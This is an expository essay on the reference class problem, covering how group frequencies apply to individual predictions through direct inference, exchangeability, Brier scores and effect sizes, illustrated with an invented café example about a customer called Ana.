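# Predicting one person's choice from group averages: the reference class problem

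## What a reference class is, and the example used throughout

A reference class is a group that a forecaster uses to predict an outcome for one of its members, based on how often that outcome has occurred in the group. An insurer who wants to know how likely a man of 50 is to reach 61 looks up what share of men of 50 have done so. The reference class here is men of 50. Doctors and weather forecasters reason the same way, mostly without using the term.

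Group averages are useful because people of different ages, places and habits differ on average in what they buy, eat and drink, so a forecaster who knows someone's group knows a little more about that person's likely choice. The reference class problem is that everyone belongs to many groups with different averages, so the forecast depends on which group the forecaster picks.

### From a group to one of its members

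The simplest argument from a group to a member is the statistical syllogism: most members of the group have some property, this individual is a member, so this individual has the property. Aristotle already accepted reasoning from what usually happens. In the modern version in Pollock's *Probable Probabilities* (2007), membership is a reason to conclude that the individual has the property if more than half of the group has it and the property is not artificially contrived. The reason gets stronger as the share rises. Pollock's example is a newspaper reader who believes a report that George Bush is visiting Guatemala because the reader thinks reports of that kind in newspapers of that kind are mostly true.

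Direct inference is the step from "a share r of the class does X, and this person is in the class" to "the probability that this person does X is r". The philosopher Thorn illustrates it in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* with a neighbour's dog called Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas and Flint is a dog, the probability that Flint has fleas is 0.05. A statistical syllogism would start from the 95% of dogs without fleas and conclude that Flint has none, without stating a probability. Some writers use the two terms interchangeably despite this difference.

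Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* describes direct inference using two sets, the reference class R and the target class T of things that have the property. The frequency of T in R is the number of things in both sets divided by the number in R. If that frequency is r, and an individual c is in R, there is a reason to conclude that the probability that c is in T is r. Other information can override this reason. Someone who has watched Flint scratch himself all afternoon should put the probability for him well above 0.05, even though the figure for dogs in general is still correct.

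Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, traces the idea of judging a single case by a group's rate at least to Leibniz, who wrote in 1714 that a child is as likely to be a boy as a girl because the two are nearly equal in number all over the world. Most people make this inference without thinking, and Williamson cites experiments in which even parrots seem to reason this way. People need it because they have records about groups but must make decisions about single cases. In an example of Pollock's, a survey can give the rate of faulty door locks for a model of car, but the owner wants to know about the locks on one car.

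### One person, many classes

Thorn adds that Flint is also a small dog, a dachshund and a brown dog, and that the share with fleas may differ in each of these groups. The English logician John Venn described the same difficulty in the nineteenth century, using a man he called John Smith. Suppose that eight in ten men aged 50 live another eleven years. A forecaster who knows only that Smith is 50 can put his chance of reaching 61 at 0.8. But Smith is also English and has tuberculosis, and each attribute puts him in another class with its own death rate. He has an indefinite number of attributes, so he belongs to an indefinite number of classes, and Venn's point was that nothing about Smith himself makes one of them the proper one.

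Venn also explained why the difficulty arises with percentages and not in ordinary logic. Consider a man of 30 who lives in India and has cancer. If nobody with his kind of cancer lives for five years, he will not live another twenty. Some men live to 50, as do some residents of India, but these facts neither change nor contradict that answer. Now ask whether he will live one more year. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men of 30 do, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. All three figures can be true together and all apply to the man, but they lead to different forecasts of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.20.

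In Venn's account, the problem is mild when one class lies inside another. Men with consumption are a subset of all men, so the forecaster can at least order the two classes from general to specific. The rates may still differ widely. In an example from Williamson, 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, compared with 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis.

Venn thought the problem was worse when the classes only overlap. In his example, which he admitted used fanciful figures, living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen and helps nine in ten consumptives. John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, must decide whether to go. Both figures could be right whether almost all consumptive Englishmen die there or almost all of them recover.

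The problem's name is usually credited to Hans Reichenbach, a German-born philosopher of science, and his 1949 book on probability. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes him: "An individual thing or event may be incorporated in many reference classes." Different probabilities will result, he wrote, and this ambiguity "has been called" the problem of the reference class, so the phrase may well have been in use before him. His remedy was to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics.

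Philosophers still disagree about how serious the problem is. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* separates a metaphysical version, about whether an event has one true probability, from an epistemic version, about how a forecaster should choose the class. It argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because forecasters can pick a method whose probabilities match the observed frequencies in whatever set of cases interests them. That may well describe good practice, but one person belongs to many sets, and somebody still has to decide which is of interest.

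### A café and a customer called Ana

The following example and its figures are invented. A café has a record of one order from each of 10,000 customers, and every order is either tea or coffee. Ana, a student, comes in one evening. The owner wants to predict what she will order but, for now, has no record of her past orders.

| Class | Customers | Tea orders | Share ordering tea | Best single guess |
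|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.40 | Coffee |
| Students | 2,000 | 600 | 0.30 | Coffee |
| Evening visitors | 1,500 | 900 | 0.60 | Tea |
| Students who visit in the evening | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | Tea |

Ana is in all four classes, and every row is counted correctly, but direct inference gives her four different probabilities of ordering tea, from 0.30 to 0.60. An owner should guess coffee if they think of her as a customer or as a student, but tea if they think of her as an evening visitor or as a student who visits in the evening.

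The figure of 0.40 for all customers is the base rate, the frequency of the choice in the whole population under study. A forecaster who knew only that Ana was a customer would have to base the prediction on this figure alone.

One class is narrower, or more specific, than another if it lies wholly inside the other and takes more attributes to define. Students are a narrower class than all customers, and the 20 evening students are a narrower class than either students or evening visitors. Students and evening visitors are competing classes because both contain Ana and neither contains the other, since 1,980 students did not come in the evening and 1,480 evening visitors are not students. Venn's aggravated case, about Madeira, has the same structure.

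The bottom row uses both of the things the owner knows about Ana, but it doesn't settle the matter because it holds only 20 people. Students seldom come to this café in the evening. If they came then as often as customers in general do, the row would hold 300. If two of the 11 tea drinkers in the row had chosen coffee that day, the tea share would have been 0.45 and the best guess would have been coffee.

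### Probabilities, guesses and the Brier score

A forecast probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an outcome is. A best single guess names the likelier outcome, which is tea if the probability of tea is above 0.5 and coffee if it is below. You can't work out the probability from the guess alone, because "coffee" is the best guess both for a customer at 0.40 and for a student at 0.30.

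The lost detail can change what the owner should do. Suppose she can start a pot of tea before Ana reaches the counter. A pot that nobody drinks costs her 1 euro, and keeping Ana waiting for tea costs her 2 euros in goodwill. Starting early has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of tea is above one third. She should therefore wait if the probability is 0.30 but put the kettle on if it is 0.40, even though her best guess is still that Ana will order coffee.

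Marking a guess is easy, because it is either right or wrong. A forecast of 0.40 is neither, whatever Ana orders. The Brier score deals with this by taking the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. For a single forecast of 0.40 that Ana will order tea, the arithmetic is:

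(0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 if she orders tea, and (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16 if she orders coffee.

The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to announce something other than what they believed. His original formula adds the squared gap for rain to the squared gap for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the simpler version above. He worked through an example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another does best to say 0.3 every time, which scores 0.42 on his scale and 0.21 on the simpler one. The ten forecasts in his example scored 0.19 on his scale and about 0.10 on the simpler one.

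Brier concluded that a forecaster without any skill should state the long-run frequency rather than name the most common outcome every time. In the café example, an owner who forecasts a 0.40 probability of tea for each of the 10,000 customers scores 0.40 × 0.36 + 0.60 × 0.16 = 0.24. If she instead forecasts 0 for tea every time, treating coffee as certain, she is right about 6,000 customers but scores 0.40, which is worse because lower scores are better.

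### From the table to a forecast

To turn these four numbers into a forecast for Ana, the owner first has to decide whether a frequency among other people gives her a probability for Ana at all. Then she has to measure how much knowing a customer's group improves her forecasts, because even a clear gap between two group averages may be little help in predicting one member's choice. After that she must choose between a broad class and a narrow one, and decide how narrow to go when the class that fits Ana best has only 20 people. The averages for students and evening visitors give conflicting forecasts, so she also needs a way to combine them or a reason to prefer one. If Ana becomes a regular, the owner can weigh Ana's own past orders against the group averages. The owner also has to check her method on many customers, because one order cannot show whether 0.30 or 0.60 was the better forecast.

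## Deciding whether a group frequency can be applied to one person

In direct inference, the café's owner would go from "30% of students order tea" to "the probability that Ana orders tea is 0.30". Some writers reject that step altogether. Richard von Mises, a mathematician who defined probability as the frequency of an outcome in an endless series of similar cases, thought that an insurer's death rate belongs only to the insured people as a group. He held that "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person, however much anyone knows about that person's health. By his standard, the café's table describes customers only as a group, and a probability that Ana orders tea is meaningless.

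The American psychologist Gordon Allport raised a different objection in 1942. Suppose that 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend. Allport thought it a fatal mistake to conclude that one particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. He argued that this delinquent is certain either to reoffend or not to, and that anyone who knew all the causes at work in the delinquent's life could predict which, barring accidents. For Allport, the delinquent's chances come from the pattern of his own life, because psychological causation is "always personal and never actuarial".

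In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) recounts the psychologist Paul Meehl's response to this passage in a 1954 book on prediction. Meehl agreed that every case is unique, but he did not accept that group membership is therefore useless to a forecaster. Recht adds that Allport's own word, "chances", is a word about probability. He also cites the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who had heard many doctors object that each patient is unique. Hill replied that if this ruled out statistics, it would also rule out clinical experience, since doctors use their memory of what happened to other patients to choose treatments.

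Allport may well have been right that existing causes settle each outcome, but the 80% is still useful. Suppose 80 of 100 delinquents will reoffend and a forecaster cannot tell which ones. Forecasting 0.8 for each gives a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better), compared with 0.20 for forecasting 1 and 0.25 for forecasting 0.5. The 0.8 describes what the forecaster knows, so it can apply even if nothing happens by chance.

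Meehl also had evidence from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave men who came before the Illinois parole board one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points. A 2000 review by Grove and colleagues, which Recht summarises, compared mechanical rules with expert judgement on 136 predictions. The rules were clearly more accurate in 46% and clearly less accurate in under 6%.

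Recht calls this contest a rigged game. Its judges score forecasters on their average success over many cases, and if the future resembles the past, a rule that repeats past frequencies is close to the best possible by construction. Meehl knew that an expert can notice things that a table misses. In his example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Meehl answered that an expert who notices broken legs should still have to show a better record over many cases. The evidence therefore favours an owner who uses group frequencies for a thousand customers over one who trusts her impressions, but it doesn't show which group's frequency she should use for Ana.

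### Treating people as exchangeable

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) distinguishes "groupist" theories like von Mises's, which attach probability to a collection of cases, from "individualist" theories, which attach it to a single event. The clearest individualist theory is the personal one, which measures a probability by the odds at which someone would bet. If the owner thinks 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 euro when Ana orders tea, the owner's personal probability is 0.30, even if she hasn't thought about any group.

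People often move from one kind of theory to the other without noticing. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure seems to come from a genetic testing company's website, which puts the risk at "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Dawid asks whether she was right to read this group figure as her own risk.

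A frequentist could justify applying a group frequency to one person only if the group's members were identical in every relevant characteristic. Repeated tosses of one coin roughly meet this condition, but café customers don't come close. The personal theory requires only that the people be exchangeable, meaning that the forecaster has no reason to treat them differently for the question at hand. Formally, her probability for a pattern of orders must depend on how many people order tea and not on who they are. With three students, she must think it just as likely that only the first orders tea as that only the third does. The students' tastes may differ a great deal, so long as she can't tell the tea drinkers from the coffee drinkers.

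Exchangeability lets the owner apply the group frequency to Ana. Suppose Ana is one of 2,000 students, and the owner learns that 600 of them ordered tea, but not which 600. Because she treats the students as exchangeable, the owner must give each the same probability, q, of having ordered tea. The number of tea orders she expects is then 2,000 × q. She knows that the number is 600, so q is 0.30 for every student, including Ana.

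In the café example Ana has not ordered yet, so the owner needs a stronger result, which the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. If the owner regards an endless series of people as exchangeable, she must believe that the share ordering tea will settle at some value p. If she learned p, she would give each person a probability p of ordering tea, independently of the others. Until then she spreads her belief over the possible values of p, and her probability for a particular sequence of n orders with k teas is the average of pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over those values, weighted by how much she believes in each. After seeing 2,000 students order, she will believe that p is close to 0.30, so her probability that Ana orders tea will also be close to 0.30.

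Exchangeability depends on what the forecaster knows, so new information can remove it. In the café's table, for example, the share ordering tea is 0.55 among the 20 students who visit in the evening and about 0.30 (589 of 1,980) among the other students. An owner who has read the whole table therefore has some reason to treat Ana differently from most students. If she still treats all students as exchangeable, she is in effect choosing students as the reference class.

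Dawid gives an example in which two such judgements conflict. A forecaster wants to estimate the risk that a student called Karl will fail his statistics exam, and at first she can't tell one student from another or one exam from another. She could treat the exams as exchangeable and use the share of his other exams that Karl fails, or treat the students as exchangeable and use the share of other students who fail statistics. Both choices are reasonable, but the two shares will usually differ, and neither uses all the results. With the full set, she could estimate both Karl's ability and the exam's difficulty. Mathematicians have worked out how to combine the two in principle, though Dawid says the method is very difficult to apply.

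Even when exchangeability holds, it may be strange to call a long-run frequency someone's risk. Suppose Karl can retake the exam, and each pass makes him more confident and each failure less so. Dawid compares his attempts to draws from an urn that starts with one red ball for a pass and one green ball for a failure. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The draws are exchangeable, and the share of red eventually settles, but it may settle anywhere between 0 and 1, depending partly on the early draws. Before the first draw, though, the sensible probability of red is one half.

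For real people, forecasters usually match on a few attributes, such as age, sex and smoking, and use the frequency among those who match. Dawid calls the result an "individualized" risk to distinguish it from an individual risk. The individualized risk depends on which attributes the forecaster picked, and it may leave out other things she knows. He concludes that objective individual risks do not exist. If asked about a prisoner up for parole, he would consider several group frequencies without binding himself to any of them, then state the odds at which he would bet. He would let others judge him by his record over many forecasts.

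### Other theories of probability

Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that a forecaster can't avoid the problem by defining probability as something other than frequency, because versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist theories also face it.

In the classical theory, a probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases, as gamblers calculate it with dice. The answer depends on how you divide the cases. Dawid points out that two coins can land in three ways if you count only the number of heads, but in four if you also note which coin is which. The probability of two heads is one third on the first count and one quarter on the second, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

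In the logical theory, a probability is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. "Ana is a student" and "Ana came in the evening" support the hypothesis that she will order tea to different degrees, so someone must decide what to include in the evidence. In the propensity theory, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, much as arsenic tends to kill. A student placing an order and a customer ordering in the evening are different set-ups, and Ana's order is an instance of both.

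Subjectivists treat probability as a degree of belief. De Finetti required only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. That avoids any choice of reference class, but it allows someone to be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as they are 1% sure that it won't. To rule this out, many subjectivists add that beliefs should match known frequencies or chances. The believer then has to decide which frequency to match, which again requires choosing a reference class. Hájek grants that some versions of all these theories avoid the problem, but he calls them "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why anyone should base a decision on the probabilities.

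Hájek distinguishes the metaphysical version of the reference class problem from the epistemological one, and he thinks the metaphysical version rests on a mistake about what a probability is. Textbooks start from unconditional probabilities and define conditional ones by division. In the café, 20% of customers are students and 6% are students who order tea, so the probability that a customer orders tea given that they are a student is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30. Hájek would start from conditional probabilities instead. On his view, a question about the probability that Ana orders tea is incomplete until it specifies a condition. The probability is 0.30 given that she is a student and 0.60 given that she came in the evening, and these figures are compatible because they have different conditions.

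Hájek concedes that his proposal does not settle which of these numbers should guide a decision. The owner should hold off making the pot of tea if she uses 0.30 and start it if she uses 0.60, so knowing that both figures are correct does not help her decide.

### Probabilities as the output of a method

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* objects that even a conditional probability is incomplete. Hájek supposed that a frequentist could state John Smith's probability of reaching 61 given that he is a consumptive Englishman aged 50, but two mortality tables may give different rates for such men. The paper treats every probability as the output of a prediction method, which specifies what to record about a case and how to turn that record into a number. A method is calibrated on a set of cases if its forecasts add up to the number of times the event happens in them.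 The paper's denial that there is a reference class problem depends on choosing a method calibrated on the cases of interest.

We can test this with the café's figures. One method uses only whether a customer is a student, and forecasts 0.30 for students and 0.425 for everyone else. Another uses only the time of the visit, and forecasts 0.60 in the evening and about 0.365 at other times.

| Set of customers | Actual tea orders | Orders forecast from student status | Orders forecast from time of visit |
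|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 customers | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 2,000 students | 600 | 600 | 734 |
| 1,500 evening visitors | 900 | 635 | 900 |
| 20 students who visit in the evening | 11 | 6 | 12 |

An owner deciding how much tea to buy for the evenings should use the second method, since the first would leave her 265 orders short. If she were planning a student event, she should use the first. For these purposes the paper is right, and nobody needs to ask which method gives the true probabilities. But Ana is both a student and an evening visitor, so the advice to pick the set of interest doesn't help the owner choose between 0.30 and 0.60. She could build a method from both attributes, which would match every row of the table but give Ana a probability of 0.55 based on only 20 people.

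The paper also acknowledges that calibration helps someone who makes many similar decisions, while a person choosing a treatment for breast cancer makes very few. Forecasts may not be calibrated on such a small set, but a method's good record still gives some reason to trust it. The paper concludes that Jolie was right to treat 87% as her own risk, as long as she understood that the figure came from a model rather than from a discovery about her body.

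### A patient's risk of a heart attack

Doctors decide daily whether a group frequency applies to one patient. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, discusses a leaflet about statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. In a certain low-risk population, 3 in 100 people will have a heart attack within ten years without the drug, and 2 in 100 with it. Doctors infer that an individual patient's risk is 3% and would fall to 2% with the drug. Hill doubted this kind of inference. He wrote in 1952 that a clinical trial shows how a group reacts, and that doctors can rarely tell from this exactly what a treatment will do for a particular patient.

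Fuller argues that when doctors talk of a patient's risk, they have a propensity in mind. When they say that a statin lowers the risk, they mean that it changes something in the patient and not just in the doctor's beliefs. He sees difficulties with this. Nobody has shown that heart attacks are matters of chance in the required sense, and even if each patient has a propensity, the group's average may be a bad estimate of it. If patients' propensities are widely spread or fall into two clusters, the average will be wrong for many of them. In a fully determined world, where everyone's true propensity is 0% or 100%, it would be wrong for all of them. Fuller notes that the rate of heart attack or stroke runs from under 1% to over 50% across common groups of patients, which suggests a wide spread. Giving everyone the average could lead doctors to treat people who have nothing to gain.

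Fuller proposes reading the 3% as a credence, a reasonable degree of belief for someone with that evidence. He compares it to drawing a ball from an urn in which 3 balls in 100 are light grey. Before looking, you should be 3% sure that your ball is light grey, even though its colour is already fixed and you have learned nothing about that particular ball. The reasoning assumes that the patient is like a random draw from the population and that the doctor has no separate evidence about her. Fuller concedes that part of the puzzle remains, because the credence still reflects a fact about the population rather than facts about the patient.

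Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that calling the number a credence doesn't settle what the number should be. The patient may belong to the population with a 3% rate and also have diabetes, smoke, or be an athlete. Each of these puts her in another class with its own rate, and a rational credence has to take account of them all. Devanesan gives the example of a patient on two drugs. Doctors may know what each drug does alone, but together their effects could add up, cancel out or do harm. If nobody knows how the drugs interact, he writes, a doctor could not rationally adopt any credence.

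Devanesan is more convincing about what is difficult. Fuller's urn example works only after someone has chosen the urn, and a doctor nearly always has some separate evidence. But Devanesan's claim about the two drugs seems too strong. A doctor who must decide today whether to prescribe the second drug will act on some estimate, even a vague one, and Devanesan himself says that anyone who needs to act needs a credence to act on. He would rather build a causal model of how the patient's attributes produce the outcome, estimate her propensity from it, and set the credence to match. This approach is attractive when the causes are well understood, but the café's owner doesn't know why evening visitors prefer tea or whether the reason applies to students.

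### Conditions for taking the step

Whatever a forecaster thinks a probability is, she can apply a group frequency to one person only if certain conditions hold. The first is that, as far as she can tell, the person resembles the people in the record in whatever affects the choice. Random drawing meets this condition by design when the group is a set of balls, but customers come in for their own reasons. If the owner had kept her record only during a heatwave, it could be accurate and still be a poor guide to what Ana will choose in November.

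The figures also have to be current. In *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds*, Emerick and Hildebrand point out that social groups change faster than natural kinds such as copper. Fashionable people in Seattle had fewer moustaches and tattoos in the early 1990s than in the 2020s, so the earlier frequencies would be a poor guide to them now.

The last condition is that the link between the group and the choice will continue to hold. Emerick and Hildebrand adapt two examples from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. All copper heated so far has expanded, so the next piece will too. All the men in a certain room are third sons, but that is no reason to expect the next man who enters to be one, unless the room belongs to a society for third sons. Both patterns have held without exception, but something explains the pattern in copper and will keep producing it.

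Emerick and Hildebrand divide arguments for racial profiling by the police into three steps. The descriptive step is that members of one race have committed some crime at a higher rate than others. The inductive step is that they will continue to do so. The normative step is that the police should therefore give that race more of their attention. Emerick and Hildebrand think there are strong objections to all three steps, but they concentrate on the inductive one. They argue that before people project a pattern like this to justify a policy, they must be able to explain it, check that the explanation still applies, and ask how the policy would change people's behaviour. They explain differences in crime rates by social causes, a large part of which is poverty resulting from a long history of racial oppression.

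Profiling can also produce the figures that seem to support it. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people each contain 100 offenders. If the police investigate half of the first group and a tenth of the second, choosing people at random, they will find about 50 offenders in the first and 10 in the second. The recorded rates are then about 5% and 1%, although the groups offend at the same rate, and an official who trusts the record will send more police to the first group. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt has described this process and calls it a ratchet effect. Convictions also make people poorer, which may eventually create a real difference in offending.

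Emerick and Hildebrand contrast this with the argument for affirmative action, which also uses racial statistics to predict that a gap will persist if nobody acts. But affirmative action is meant to close the gap, so if it succeeds, it removes the pattern that justified it. They conclude that someone can consistently accept the inference about race in one case and reject it in the other. Some critics of profiling instead argue that people have a moral right not to be judged by whatever is statistically associated with their race. That objection might also defeat the argument for affirmative action.

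A defender of profiling could reply that a pattern may be reliable even if nobody can explain it. Emerick and Hildebrand grant that betting on such a pattern can be a sensible way to pursue a goal, but they deny that the person betting has justified the prediction. This seems too strict as a rule for all forecasting. A pattern that has held for years is some reason to expect it next week, and the café's owner need not know why students prefer coffee before she uses the figure of 0.30. The demand for an explanation is more convincing where acting on a forecast changes what it predicts. If the owner stopped offering tea to students because of that figure, fewer of them would order it, and next year's record would appear to confirm her forecast.

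## Measuring how much a group difference tells you about one person

A group frequency can apply to someone and still do little to improve the forecast. In the café example, 30% of students order tea, compared with 40% of all customers. The owner can measure how much knowing who is a student improves her forecasts by comparing their Brier scores with and without that information.

### The gain from knowing a customer's group

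Suppose a share p of a group orders tea, and the owner forecasts the same probability f for every member. Each tea order scores (1 − f)² and each coffee order scores f², so her average score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f². Multiplying this out and rearranging gives:

average score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part, p(1 − p), is the variance of the group's orders when tea counts as 1 and coffee as 0. It is largest, at 0.25, when the group splits evenly, and zero when the group always orders the same drink. The second part is a penalty for forecasting anything other than the group's frequency. The owner can avoid this penalty by setting f equal to p. She can reduce the first part only by learning something that separates the group's tea drinkers from its coffee drinkers.

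If she forecasts the base rate of 0.40 for everyone, the penalty is (0.40 − 0.30)² = 0.01 for students and (0.40 − 0.425)² = 0.000625 for the other customers, who order tea 42.5% of the time. Students make up a fifth of the customers, so the average penalty is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.000625 = 0.0025. If she forecasts each group's own frequency instead, she removes this penalty, and her score falls from 0.2400 to 0.2375.

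Statisticians call the 0.0025 the variance between groups and the remaining 0.2375 the variance within groups. The two always add up to the total variance, here 0.24, so student status accounts for about 1% of the variance in what customers order. Time of visit accounts for more, because evening visitors order tea 60% of the time and everyone else about 36.5%.

| What the owner knows | Brier score | Share of variance between groups | Correct best guesses |
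|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | 0.2400 | 0% | 60% |
| Whether the customer is a student | 0.2375 | 1.0% | 60% |
| Whether the visit is in the evening | 0.2329 | 2.9% | 63% |

These gains are exact for the 10,000 customers in the record but could be smaller for new customers, because the frequencies may have changed.

With two groups, the variance between them equals w(1 − w)d², where w is the share of people in one group and d is the gap between the two frequencies. Doubling the gap therefore quadruples the gain. Group size matters too, because knowing who belongs to a very unusual group can't improve the average forecast much if that group makes up 1% of customers.

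Knowing a person's group changes the best guess only if the group's frequency and the base rate are on opposite sides of one half. In both groups, students and non-students, fewer than half choose tea, so the owner guesses coffee for everyone and is right 6,000 times, whether or not she knows who is a student. When she knows the time of the visit, she guesses tea for the 1,500 evening visitors. She is then right for 900 of them instead of 600, which brings the total to 6,300.

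A better Brier score doesn't always lead to better decisions. The owner starts a pot of tea early if the probability of tea is above one third. At the base rate of 0.40 she starts one for everyone, and the 6,000 pots that nobody drinks cost her 1 euro each. If she knows who is a student, she waits for students to order. That costs her 2 euros for each of the 600 who want tea but saves 1 euro for each of the 1,400 who don't, so she is 200 euros better off. The time of the visit is a stronger predictor than student status, but knowing it saves her nothing, because 0.60 and 0.365 are both above one third and she would start the pot either way.

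### Groups that differ on a measured trait

Many choices are amounts, such as how much to spend or how long to wait. To describe a group difference in an amount, researchers usually divide the gap between the two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how far people typically are from their own group's average. They call the result an effect size.

If two groups of equal size each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are 0.5 apart, then each group's average is 0.25 from the overall average. The variance between groups is therefore 0.25² = 0.0625. The variance within groups is 1, so the total is 1.0625. Group membership explains 0.0625 / 1.0625, or about 6%, of the variance.

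A forecaster who doesn't know a person's group should predict the overall average for everyone. Her typical error, the square root of the average squared error, is √1.0625, or about 1.03. If she knows the group and predicts its average, her typical error is 1. Knowing the group reduces her typical error by about 3%.

If we pick one person at random from each group, the gap between them averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The person from the group with the higher average is higher whenever this gap is above zero, which happens 64% of the time. The same calculation gives the following figures for other effect sizes.

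| Gap between averages, in standard deviations | Share of variance explained | Reduction in typical error | Chance that a random member of the higher group scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.5% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 3% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 7% | 71% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 11% | 76% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 29% | 92% |

Each row describes one difference in three ways, and a writer can make it sound large or small by choosing among them. The right figure depends on the task. For predicting how much one person will spend, it's the reduction in error, which is close to zero when the groups differ by half a standard deviation. But the same difference lets you pick which of two people will spend more 64% of the time instead of 50%, which is a real advantage if that's the task.

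### Certainty about an average and spread among people

With enough data, a researcher can be almost certain that two averages differ and still be unable to predict much about any one person. In the café's record, the tea shares of students and other customers differ by 12.5 percentage points. If we treat the customers as a random sample, the standard error of that gap, which measures how far chance alone is likely to move it, is about 1.2 points. A gap ten times its standard error is beyond reasonable doubt, yet student status accounts for only 1% of the variance in orders. A record ten times as long would make the owner even surer of the gap, but student status would still account for only 1% of the variance.

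*An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) calls the precision of an estimate "inferential uncertainty" and the spread of individual results "outcome variability". Kucharski's *The popularity of the average* describes the paper's hypothetical example, in which people who play violent video games score slightly higher for aggressiveness, on average, than people who play other games. In a study of 100 people, the error bars around the two averages are wide. With 800 people, the bars are about a third as long, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of people. The spread of individual scores stays the same, so many players of violent games still score lower than many players of other games.

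In three randomised experiments, Zhang and colleagues showed people the same findings presented in different ways. Readers, including some experts, often took shorter error bars to mean that individual outcomes were easier to predict, and they overestimated the size of the effects.

Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) compared two kinds of chart in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*. One showed 95% confidence intervals, which indicate where the average probably lies, and the other showed 95% prediction intervals, which indicate where one new person's result probably lies. For a group of 400 people with a standard deviation of 1, the first interval extends about 0.1 either side of the average and the second about 2. In the study, people who saw confidence intervals overestimated the effect of a treatment and were willing to pay more for the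 treatment than people who saw prediction intervals. A forecaster who reads that two groups "differ significantly" should therefore look for the standard deviation before using the difference to predict what one member will do.

### Averages that describe nobody

An average may not resemble any of the people it comes from. Visitors to a livestock show in 1906 guessed the weight of an ox, and the statistician Francis Galton found that their average guess was 1,197 pounds, exactly the ox's weight. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023), in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, point out that only one visitor guessed 1,197. The guesses ranged from under 1,000 pounds to over 1,400, so it would be odd to conclude that people judged the weight perfectly.

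McManus and colleagues argue that psychologists often draw such conclusions. A paper may report that participants judged one act worse than another when only the averages differ in that direction. In a survey of 588 members of the public and 244 researchers, most respondents took such statements to describe most participants. But McManus and colleagues found published claims that were true of only a small minority of participants. They also used simulated data to show that averages can form a pattern that no participant shares.

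This could mislead the café's owner. Suppose ten customers rate both drinks out of 10. Nine of them give coffee 6 and tea 5, and the tenth gives coffee 0 and tea 10. Tea has the higher average rating, 5.5 against 5.4, but nine of the ten will order coffee. To predict choices, the owner needs to know how many people prefer each drink, which average ratings don't show.

Comparing ratings from different people is even riskier. McManus and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Michael Birnbaum in which some participants rated how large the number 9 is and others rated 221. The average rating was higher for 9, presumably because people compared 9 with other small numbers and 221 with numbers in the hundreds. Nobody who saw both numbers would call 9 the larger one. McManus and colleagues therefore recommend that, where possible, researchers have each participant judge both options and then report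 how many show the pattern.

In the Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging*, Richard Morey gives the example of a café owner with 20 regular customers. Over 30 days she sells them 300 coffees and 300 teas, decides that they have no preference, and takes coffee off the menu. But each customer had ordered the same drink every day, so the half who drank coffee stop coming.

Jane's figure of 50% was still a sound forecast for a customer she knew nothing about. She was wrong to conclude that each customer was equally likely to order either drink. The same totals could have come from 20 people who chose at random every morning, in which case dropping coffee might have done little harm. Jane could have told the two situations apart by recording what each customer ordered, not just the totals.

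### How much real groups differ

The café's shares of 1% and 3% are invented, but they are close to what researchers find in real groups. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), Falk and colleagues measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust and two kinds of reciprocity in about 80,000 people from 76 countries. To measure patience, for example, they asked people to choose between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months. They changed the later amount after each answer, so five questions were enough to find roughly how large it had to be for the person to wait. They combined the result with each person's own rating of how willing they were to wait.

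Falk and colleagues compared every pair of countries on each trait and found that between 78% and 83% of the differences were statistically significant. Yet differences between countries accounted for only about 10% of the variance among individuals, ranging from 7% for negative reciprocity (the willingness to punish unfair treatment) to 13.5% for patience.

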